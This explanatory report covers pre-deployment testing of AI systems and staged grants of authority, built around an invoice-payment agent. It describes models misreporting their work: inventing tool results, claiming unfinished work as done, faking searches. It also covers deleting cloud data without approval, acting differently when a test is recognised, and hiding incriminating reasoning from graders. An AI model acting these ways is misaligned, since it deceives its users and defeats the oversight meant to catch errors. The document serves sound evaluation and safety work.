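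A fraudster can also try again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed all ten tests of each step. It calculates how many attempts the agent could make while its chance of completing the whole task stays at or below 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the test results support up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, they support only 10. For the invoice trial, the equivalent question is whether a fraudster who gets new bank details into the records, but fails to get the payment approved, can carry on from there the following week.

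The calculation is also invalid if the inputs change, though the company can correct for a known change. If half the trial invoices are faulty and only 2% of the real ones are, it can reweight the results, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes. Suppose the agent gets 4% of faulty invoices wrong and 1% of good ones. Its error rate in the trial is 2.5%, but on the real mix it would be about 1.1%. Reweighting can't correct for a kind of invoice that the trial left out.

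All these formulas also assume that the agent is as likely to fail on the job as in the trial. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their version of this the transport assumption, and note that the test does not check it. If the agent asks for approval before a payment only when it recognises a test, then 299 clean cases are no evidence about what it will do at work, and running more of them would not help.

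## How can a system be tried on real work before it is allowed to act?

An organisation can try a system on real work without acting on its answers, so mistakes do no damage. In a replay, the system handles past cases. In a silent trial, it handles live cases while the existing process makes every decision. Either method can supply hundreds of realistic cases in their real proportions, but the organisation can't observe what the system's actions would have led to.

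### How replay works

To replay last month's invoices, the company draws a random sample, because a manager who picks cases by hand tends to pick memorable ones. For each invoice, the company restores what the clerk could see at the time, such as the order, the delivery record and the supplier's file, and removes everything that came later, including the clerk's decision. The agent then makes its own decision in a copy of the accounts system that can't send payments or emails, and the company grades its decisions by a procedure fixed beforehand.

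Removing the later information requires care. If the clerk disputed an invoice and the copied supplier file still contains the word "disputed", the agent can score well by reading the answer.

Replay is easy to repeat, so the company can give several candidates the same invoices. *CARE* (2026), which describes a method for improving customer-service agents, similarly tests every candidate on the same fixed set of simulated cases. It compares a candidate with the current version on live customers only after that test.

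Agents that use tools are harder to replay. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a "mock" replay, in which the tools return the results recorded the first time, from a "live" one, in which the agent queries real systems that have changed since. Mock replay is safer, but it works only if the new agent makes the same requests as the old one. If the new agent requests a delivery record that nobody opened last month, the recording will not contain it.

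### OpenAI's test on 1.3 million conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a large test of whether replaying old ChatGPT conversations with a new model could predict how often that model would misbehave after release (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

The Deployment Simulation method started with a random sample of users' messages to an older model. For each message, the researchers kept the conversation up to that point, deleted the older model's reply and everything after it, and had the new model write a reply. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. For each kind already on the list, an AI grader measured how often it occurred, and the researchers used that rate as their forecast for the new model after release. Once the model was released, they ran the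 same grader on its real conversations and compared the results with the forecasts.

They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished work.

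The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence, because the researchers analysed the earlier releases only in retrospect. They registered one set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, without having seen the outcomes, which they first looked at on 21 April. These are five of the 20 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

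| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming unfinished work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast rate for this behaviour was 21 times too low. Based on the forecast and GPT-5.2's rate, one would have expected the behaviour to become rare, but it became three times as common. The forecast of a threefold rise in invented tool results was almost exactly right.

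### Did replay beat simpler forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others in every model. On the published GPT-5.4 figures, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, and simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives about 0.87.

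It matters more whether replay can predict which behaviours will become more common and which less. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Challenging Prompts covers only nine kinds of disallowed content, so there were 27 comparisons across three changes of model. The actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

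Only four of the 13 were blind GPT-5.4 forecasts. Also, three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism. The test found no unsafe replies on that topic from any model, so it predicted no change, which the researchers scored as wrong. Without those three cases, replay was right in nine of ten and the older test in seven.

Nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, but a company could look at the behaviours for which the forecast shows a large change. On the published rates, replay predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 comparisons and got the direction right in 10 of those 12, so a large predicted change seems worth acting on. Where the actual change was small, replay got the direction right in 8 of 14 comparisons and Challenging Prompts in 9, little better than chance.

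Replay did not beat the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer than this forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, and there was no statistical evidence that replay was better (*p* = 0.6567). The scoring gives most weight to common behaviours and large misses. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have scored almost the same. Williams and colleagues point out that replay was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours chosen because they changed.

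Replay estimated the rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts on six of nine behaviours (*p* = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmed, because they had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they registered before the release had shown no significant advantage over either alternative. Both corrections they report made replay look worse.

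OpenAI built the models, supplied the data, ran the study and graded the results with another of its own models. Outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private. Using the same grader for both the forecast and the outcome also hides some mistakes. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts in both, the forecast can look perfect even though both rates are half what they should be. If it never detects some kind of misbehaviour, both rates will be zero and the forecast will look accurate again.

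The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had run it then. An audit of real conversations after GPT-5.4's release found no new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages.

The study measured misconduct, so it doesn't show that replay can predict how accurately an agent matches invoices. But the company can still use the study's comparisons. Before crediting a replay with predicting the new agent's error rate, the company should check whether last month's error rate would have predicted it just as well.

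### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the test environment differs from the real one, or because the old inputs differ from the new ones. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The inputs in this replay matched the real ones, so any difference from GPT-5.4's actual rate had to come from the environment. The difference between this replay and the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations had to come from the inputs.

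The two errors multiply. Suppose the agent wrongly approves 20 of every 1,000 invoices on the job, 10 when the company replays those same invoices, and 15 when it replays the previous quarter's. The replay environment halved the measured error rate, and the older invoices raised it by half. The forecast of 15 is only a quarter too low because the two errors partly cancel, which they may not do in another trial.

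The environment caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's study. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed.

Older inputs mattered less, but the rate of a typical behaviour varied more during one release than it changed from one release to the next. OpenAI had changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation, but the researchers now think the most recent conversations would have been the better choice.

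A company can check its test environment before judging a new agent by replaying last month's invoices through the system it already uses and comparing the results with what that system actually did. OpenAI reported a check like this in the GPT-5.6 system card, its July 2026 document on the model's safety tests. When it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be chance. OpenAI had also changed the simulation too much to check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. A company that wants to learn how good its forecasts are should keep a copy of the set-up that produced them.

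### Does a replayed case look like a test?

Models can often recognise a test when asked. Replay should make this harder, because a real person wrote the request for a real purpose. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge transcripts of its own work. It labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts in each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.12% of replayed conversations and 5.38% of real ones. Many of the false alarms came from real users who were trying out what the model could do or asking for help with school assignments.

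Explicit reasoning about oversight followed the same pattern. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of replayed ones, and between 0.84% and 76% of ordinary tests, depending on the test.

This is good evidence that replay removes the obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It doesn't rule out subtler ones, because the researchers did not ask GPT-5.2 to compare a real and a replayed ChatGPT conversation side by side. GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in the conversations it was continuing, whereas a new model continues another model's conversation and may notice that the earlier replies aren't its own.

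### Simulated tools

An agent can't safely replay its work on live systems, since it might do the damage the trial is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools. When the agent tried to read a file or send a request, the second model wrote the result. They tested this method on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to agents.

The simulator needed a lot of help to be realistic. The researchers gave it the original record of the task, the program's files from that time, a searchable collection of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. The simulator could also run many commands on the copied files and return the true result. To measure realism, the researchers showed another model the real and simulated continuations of the same task and asked which was real. Without this help, the simulation passed as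 the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, where 50% means the judge could not tell them apart.

A simulation can look realistic and still be wrong. If the invoice agent asks a simulated database whether a delivery arrived, "received on 3 March" will look plausible whether or not it did. For agents, it matters more that the replay produces misbehaviour at the same rates as real work. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding work, the rates matched the real ones roughly within the margin of error. But the researchers used only tasks for which they had complete files, and a company with patchier records may get less accurate results.

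OpenAI used the method again for GPT-5.6 Sol. The replay suggested that this model would take actions users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI then monitored staff use and found an increase of similar size. This agreement is encouraging, but some of the replayed tasks came from staff use of a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on the old model's work. The simulation passed as real in 42% of comparisons this time, but the judge was a newer model, so realism may not have declined.

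OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reported that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the grader relied on that reasoning, as OpenAI's graders had for GPT-5.6, some of the drop may be due to the grader missing more misbehaviour.

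### Can outsiders run a replay?

People outside OpenAI have no access to its users' conversations, so the researchers tried replay on WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of its conversations with each of three models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

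Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour, such as fabricating facts, from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, including false claims of completed work, than for the others. This was because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

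They also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge, and acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model and might share the preference.

For the invoice agent, the company is the insider because it has its own invoices and the vendor doesn't. A vendor's results on other customers' invoices are more like results on WildChat. They allow a rough comparison of products but can't adequately replace results on the company's own records.

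### How a silent trial works

Replay uses stored cases, and storage can change them. A silent trial avoids this by using cases as they arrive. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for it.

The accounts system would send each new invoice to the clerk and the invoice agent at the same time. The agent could read the live records but not change them. The system would store the agent's decision and the time it was made, hidden from the clerk, who would decide as usual. Later, someone who doesn't know which decision came from whom would judge the disagreements and a random sample of the cases where the two agreed, since both may have missed the same fault.

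The clerk must not see the agent's decisions. If the clerk rechecks an invoice because the agent flagged it, the clerk's record improves and the comparison no longer shows how either would have done alone.

Live running can reveal problems that a replay may miss, such as an order that reaches the database an hour after its invoice, or a backlog at the end of the month. But it is slower, because the company has to wait for cases to arrive. The company also can't test another candidate on the same month unless it saves the inputs, and that second test would be a replay.

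### A fault that appeared only on live scans

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which a silent trial caught a serious fault. The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto had developed a model to predict from an ultrasound scan whether an infant with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine, would need surgery. Most cases resolve without treatment, but finding out which ones need surgery can involve years of scans and some painful tests.

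The hospital had trained and tested the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. On a random fifth of the scans, it had an AUROC of 0.90, a measure of how well its risk scores separated the kidneys that needed surgery from the others (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It caught 92% of the kidneys that needed surgery and correctly cleared 69% of the others.

From August to December 2020, the model ran silently on 523 new scans while doctors treated the children as usual. The AUROC fell to 0.50. The model classed every kidney as needing surgery, so it caught all the ones that did.

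The researchers first suspected that the cause was younger patients and a shift in the proportions of left and right kidneys. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Then they found that the original scans were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. They had put the new scans through the same preparation as the old ones, but when they also converted them to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.84 using the image alone and 0.85 with age and side.

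The researchers retrained the model on the old and new scans together, then tested the repair in a second silent trial on 711 further scans. The version with age and side reached 0.91.

The original test could not have found this fault, because the random fifth came from the same files as the training scans. A replay from that archive would have missed it too. A hospital that had gone straight to using the model would have received a warning about every child, and the doctors might have ignored all the warnings or ordered unnecessary tests.

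Even the repaired model might be less useful than its AUROC of 0.91 suggests. In the second trial, it caught 97% of the 75 kidneys that needed surgery but correctly cleared only 54% of the 636 that didn't. That comes to about 73 correct warnings and 290 false ones. Whether about four false alarms for each correct warning are acceptable depends on what a doctor does after a warning, which the AUROC doesn't measure.

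### What silent trials usually leave out

Many other silent trials report only figures like these. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC or the share of warnings that were correct. Far fewer checked the model's output against what was true of the patients in that clinic, and how thoroughly they did so varied greatly. The studies also paid relatively little attention to how staff would use the tool or what patients and clinicians thought of it.

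The review found no formal guidelines for conducting such trials. Lana Tikhomirov, a researcher on the review, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials focused on measures with no clinical use. A trial may have checked more than its article reports, so the review is better evidence of what researchers publish than of everything hospitals do.

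The Toronto team found that the tool took less than a minute to give an answer, and that 68% of the 44 patients and families who responded to a questionnaire supported using AI in their care. Some of the others worried that AI would replace contact with the doctor. A silent trial can collect such opinions, but people may react to a warning on the screen differently than their answers suggest.

### When the action would have changed what happened next

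In the Toronto trials, a kidney counted as needing surgery if a surgeon operated on it. If the model warned about a child whose surgeon decided to wait, the trial counted the warning as a false alarm, but an early operation might have spared the child some kidney damage. Nobody can tell from the records, because the operation never took place.

In both replay and silent trials, each case has an outcome only for the action that someone actually took. That outcome also applies to the system if it would have done the same, but otherwise the outcome of its choice is missing. The missing outcomes are often the most important ones, because the cases where the system would act differently are the reason for considering it.

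How much this matters depends on the job. Whether an invoice matches its order doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the company can grade the agent's flags without knowing what would have followed. But if the agent's job includes writing to suppliers, the result depends on their replies, and the company can't see how they would have replied to letters that were never sent. Some suppliers would have corrected the invoice, while others might have argued or found a way around the agent.

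Errors also can't build up in a silent trial as they would on the job, because the clerk keeps the records in order and the agent starts each invoice from a database without its own past mistakes. The company could give the agent a private copy of the database to update, but over time the copy would record payments that never happened. OpenAI's study replayed one reply at a time, so errors couldn't build up there either, though the researchers say that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their early forecasts.

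*AI as an intervention* recommends combining silent trials with off-policy evaluation, which uses the outcomes of past decisions to estimate how a different way of deciding would have turned out. Suppose the company used to toss a coin to decide whether to query a small discrepancy or simply pay. Queried invoices cost it $12 each on average, including staff time, and the others cost $40. The company can then estimate that an agent that would query all of them would cost it about $12 per invoice, even though the agent has never queried one. If the agent would query some and pay the rest, the company averages the cost over the invoices where the coin toss led to the same decision the agent would have made. If the odds were uneven, the company gives less likely matches more weight, so a match that had a one-in-ten chance counts ten times.

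Real clerks query invoices that look suspicious rather than choosing at random, so the queried invoices may have been worse from the start. The suspicion may come from a phone call that nobody wrote down, but the method works only if the records contain everything that affected both the clerk's choice and the outcome. It also fails if no clerk has ever done what the agent proposes, because there are then no records of that action to reweight.

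A silent trial also leaves out the effect of the system's advice on the people who receive it. A clerk who sees the agent's flags may catch more faults, or may stop looking at invoices it has not flagged. Measuring this effect requires someone to use the output, and even in medicine few developers seem to have taken this step. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes a study of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. The researchers linked only 2.5% of them to registered trials on new patients, and found that three had been through an evaluation of clinical effectiveness. They may have missed some unregistered work, but hardly enough to change the conclusion that few devices have been tested this way.

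## How should a system be given more authority during the trial?

An organisation should give a system more authority one task at a time, as its record on each task justifies, and should be able to withdraw that authority immediately. The system's decisions have no effect in replays and silent trials, so at some point it has to act on real work. Granting authority in stages limits the damage if the system turns out not to be ready.

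### The usual stages

Most schemes follow some version of five stages. The system first observes people doing the work, then drafts decisions that nobody carries out. Next it acts only after a person approves each action. Later it acts without approval while a person checks a sample of its actions, and finally it acts alone.

Two proposals divide these stages differently. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that learns one professional's way of working. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes how a company could organise its records and rules around AI agents.

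| Stage | Digital Apprentice | Agentic Company OS |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Observe-only: watches people work and produces no output | No such stage |
| Draft | Sandbox: a person reviews every draft | Shadow: drafts actions but never carries them out |
| Act after approval | Draft: a person approves each output before it has any outside effect | Assist: a person approves each action |
| Act with sampled checks | No such stage | Autonomous-sampled: acts, and a person spot-checks a fraction |
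| Act alone | Autonomous: acts under monitoring, and a person handles exceptions | Full: acts freely, with an audit afterwards |

### Why authority should attach to a skill

Both schemes grant authority for individual skills, such as approving small payments, rather than for the agent as a whole. In Larsen and Moghaddam's example, a sales agent may decide alone whether a potential customer is worth pursuing, but on the same call it only drafts contract terms that nobody sends. This is sensible because a good record at one task is weak evidence of how the agent will do at another, and mistakes do more harm in some tasks than in others. For the invoice agent, flagging invoices, paying them, writing to suppliers and changing bank details should count as separate skills.

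Two skills that are safe separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can both change a supplier's bank details and pay invoices can complete a fraud that neither permission would allow alone. Accounts departments often give these jobs to different people for this reason, and a company should keep them apart for agents too. Because the skills share one model, a failure at one is also a reason to recheck similar ones. If the agent misreads currencies on invoices, it will probably misread them on credit notes.

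The agent must not be able to give itself more authority. Larsen and Moghaddam route every outside action through a permission check in ordinary software. Only a person can raise a skill's permission level, though a fixed program may lower it. They acknowledge that the check covers the skill but not the content of the action, so an agent permitted to make payments could pay any amount to anyone unless something else limits it.

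### The Digital Apprentice's promotion rule

Weber and Taneja set out exact conditions for promotion. They divide an agent's outputs on one skill into windows of equal size. For each window, they calculate the *correction rate*, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. To move from observing to drafting, an agent needs only a person's authorisation after an observation period. Each later promotion requires all of the following:

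- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The correction rate is at or below a fixed limit.
- If the organisation has a validated way of scoring quality, a large enough share of the outputs reaches the minimum score.
- A person has explicitly authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded this.

The system withdraws authority automatically, without anyone's permission, if the correction rate rises above a separate limit or if it is too uncertain because the cases are unlike those it has seen before. To regain the authority, the agent must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because demoting a good agent wastes some of the clerk's time, while leaving a bad one in place can do far more harm.

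The requirement to improve is harder to defend. An agent that never needs correction can't lower its correction rate from three windows earlier, so it will never be promoted under the rule as written. With windows of 100 outputs, an agent whose true rate stays at 4% will appear to have improved just over 40% of the time, by chance. An organisation would lose little by dropping this condition and relying on the fixed limit.

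The scheme also has no stage with sampled checks. Once the agent acts alone, a person steps in only for exceptions, so corrections may become rare even if errors don't. Automatic demotion then depends on a measure that largely no longer tracks errors. Larsen and Moghaddam's sampled stage avoids this if the sample is random.

Neither paper tests its rules for granting authority. Weber and Taneja ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, in which one AI model wrote answers and another scored them from 0 to 1. Adding material on the professional's methods raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. The average fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. These scores describe the answers before anyone had reviewed them, and no skill was promoted or demoted during the pilot. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals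 and present the pilot only as an illustration.

Larsen and Moghaddam argue for a design that nobody has yet benchmarked, and they leave open how a skill's results should raise its level. Their main measure for a pilot is the time it takes to reach full autonomy, checked against how often performance gets worse or the company has to reverse a change. This is risky, because a team that wants a good figure has a reason to promote the skill early. Their rollback drill is more useful. The company returns the skill to shadow and confirms that staff can go back to their old tools the same day.

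### What published thresholds let through

Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025) give specific numbers in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*. Their agents help release software, for example by deciding whether to withdraw a version that is causing errors. At the lowest of four tiers, an agent only makes recommendations. At the second it acts with approval, at the third it acts without approval inside narrow limits, and at the fourth it has full authority, subject to an off switch and continuous audit. The table shows how often an agent that falls short would still pass, assuming that its decisions are independent.

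| Promotion | Published condition | Agent that falls short | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| To acting with approval | 85% accuracy over 30 decisions | Right 80% of the time | 26% |
| To acting within limits | 90% approval over 50 actions | Deserves approval 85% of the time | 22% |
| To full authority | 95% success and no policy violations over 100 releases | Violates policy in 1% of releases | 37%, if it meets the success condition |

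The first condition requires 26 correct decisions out of 30. An agent that is right 90% of the time deserves to pass, but it would fail about 18% of the time. If a failed agent may try again on 30 new decisions, an agent that is right only 80% of the time has a 69% chance of passing within four attempts. The Digital Apprentice has a similar weakness because it offers a new chance of promotion after each window.

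A weak test matters least at the first promotion, because a person still approves every action afterwards, and most at the last. By the formula for clean records, 100 releases without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of about 3%. At the 3.2 releases a day in the paper's case study, that rate would mean a violation roughly every ten days.

The case study doesn't show that the thresholds work. The agent moved to the second tier after two weeks and to the third after four, and never reached the fourth. Baqar and colleagues describe the results as "anonymized/simulated", and they give two figures for the share of the agent's decisions that people overrode, 12.6% in their table and 14.3% in their text. Both are above 10%, so it is unclear whether the agent had met the 90% approval condition before its second promotion.

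### Why approval rates mislead

An approval rate depends on the reviewer as well as the agent. Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, which found such complacency in experts as well as novices, particularly when other tasks competed for their attention.

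An experiment with radiologists shows how large the effect can be. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 scans, 12 of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. Invoices are easier to check than scans, but a clerk who has approved 90 good payments in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be faulty.

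If the invoice agent is wrong on 5% of invoices and the clerk notices two in five of its errors, the clerk will correct 2% of invoices. Judging the agent by its correction rate would understate its error rate by more than half.

Rejections cause a different problem because, as in a silent trial, nobody sees the outcome of the action. If the clerk approves 90 of 100 proposed payments and two of those are wrong, the agent's error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 12%, depending on how many of the ten rejected payments were also wrong. A second person can often tell from the documents whether a rejection was right, but not if the rejected action was a letter to a supplier.

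An approval rate also becomes less reliable once a promotion depends on it. A clerk may stop correcting small faults after hearing that corrections are delaying the project. A vendor can tune the agent to pass doubtful invoices to the clerk without a recommendation, so that they don't count toward the rate. In the Digital Apprentice, the system stores the reviewer's corrections and uses them to steer later outputs. This should improve the work, but it also fits the agent to what one reviewer notices. If the clerk never looks at delivery records, the correction rate can fall to zero while the agent keeps paying for goods that never arrived.

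### How to check the reviewer

Telling reviewers to be careful is not enough. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent people from relying too much on automated advice.

Weber and Taneja recommend seeded checks, in which the organisation plants faulty items and counts how many the reviewer catches. Suppose the company plants 40 faulty payment proposals over a month and the clerk catches 24, or 60%. If the clerk corrected 3% of the agent's real proposals, the true error rate is probably about 5%. With only 40 planted items, a rate from 4% to 7% is plausible, and the true rate will be higher still if the planted faults are easier to spot than real ones. The payment software must block the planted items even if the clerk approves them.

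The company can get a better measure by continuing the silent trial on a small scale. For a random tenth of invoices, the clerk decides before seeing the agent's proposal, and someone else judges the disagreements. This takes more of the clerk's time, but the agent's advice can't influence the clerk's decision. The company should base promotions on these invoices and use the approval rate mainly as a warning, since a sudden rise in corrections is still worth investigating.

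### Driverless-car permits

California law requires manufacturers of driverless vehicles to gain authority in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026, summarised in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Ordinary cars therefore need at least 100,000 test miles before commercial driverless service, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

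Mileage alone would be weak evidence, because even 50,000 miles without a crash would show, at 95% confidence, only that the car crashes less often than about once every 17,000 miles. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7* therefore requires more than mileage. Before using public roads, a manufacturer must test its cars under controlled conditions that resemble the roads, weather and traffic they will face. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe. It may not charge passengers during testing.

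Manufacturers must also report every system failure that made the safety driver take over, whatever a simulation predicts would have happened without the takeover. This only partly solves the problem of missing outcomes, because nobody can know whether the car would have crashed, but it stops the manufacturer from using its own simulation to remove the failure from the record. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be to record every correction the clerk makes, even if the vendor argues that the error was harmless.

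Permission to run a commercial self-driving service covers only the conditions in the permit, so a good record on city streets doesn't entitle a company to start on freeways. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to get new approval before it adds a new type of road, a new area or different hours, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. For an ordinary car, the application requires an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles.

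The DMV can also withdraw authority immediately. According to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), it suspended the commercial and driverless-testing permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, on 24 October 2023, under earlier rules and with no end date. Three weeks earlier, another car had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her about 20 feet. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023) reported the DMV's claim that Cruise had at first shown investigators only the first part of the crash video, which Cruise denied. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so in effect the DMV moved it back a stage. The DMV based the suspension on both what Cruise had reported and how its cars drove. A company could likewise withdraw an agent's authority for a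 false work report, even if no payment went wrong.

On 11 November 2026 the DMV imposed a narrower restriction on Waymo, banning its driverless cars from California's freeways. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three Waymo cars had driven into a freeway construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day another had tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. After the ban, Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, but continued to carry passengers on city streets and to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

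Similar incidents had happened in May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, and that the DMV said the November incidents came after corrective action. Waymo points out that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, but the fix had not worked well enough. The DMV now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it considers lifting the ban. A company should likewise require good results from a demoted agent on new cases of the kind that went wrong before restoring its authority.

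### Testing in real conditions under the EU's AI Act

California requires a minimum amount of testing, while the European Union's AI Act concentrates on protecting the people a test affects. Article 60, as adopted in 2024, covers pre-market tests in real-world conditions for systems that the Act lists as high-risk. The list includes tools that rank job applicants, like the one the rail operator was considering, but would not normally include an invoice agent.

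The provider must submit a testing plan to the national authority and obtain its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The provider usually has to register the test as well. A test may last six months, and the provider can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why. Participants must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason, though the Act makes an exception for some police uses. Qualified people must oversee the test. The provider must report any serious incident and either reduce the danger at once or suspend the test.

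The Act also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This is a good rule for trials outside the Act's scope too, because a company can remove a wrong flag in seconds but may never recover a payment to a fraudster. None of these conditions sets a minimum accuracy or number of cases, so a provider can comply with all of them and still learn too little to justify relying on the system.

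### Taking the invoice agent through the stages

Suppose 300 of the company's 500 weekly invoices are for $500 or less, and 50 are for between $5,000 and $10,000. The company could set limits like these.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Who checks | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Decides on every invoice, hidden from the clerk | An independent grader | At most one wrong approval in 473 random invoices of $500 or less |
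| Act after approval | Prepares payments of up to $10,000 | The clerk approves each one, including planted faults | Four weeks with no duplicate, wrong amount or damaged record |
| Act with sampled checks | Pays invoices of up to $500 from existing suppliers, and at most $1,000 per supplier a week | The clerk checks a random 60 payments a week | A new draft-stage test on larger invoices |

The approval stage tests things that a silent trial can't, such as whether the agent sends a payment twice when the bank's system is slow to respond. Four weeks is enough to expose common faults of this kind but not rare ones. The finance director authorises each promotion in writing.

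The payment software should enforce both the payment limit and the supplier limit, because an agent can ignore an instruction. With only the payment limit, a fraudster who guessed that it was $500 could send twenty invoices for $490 and collect $9,800.

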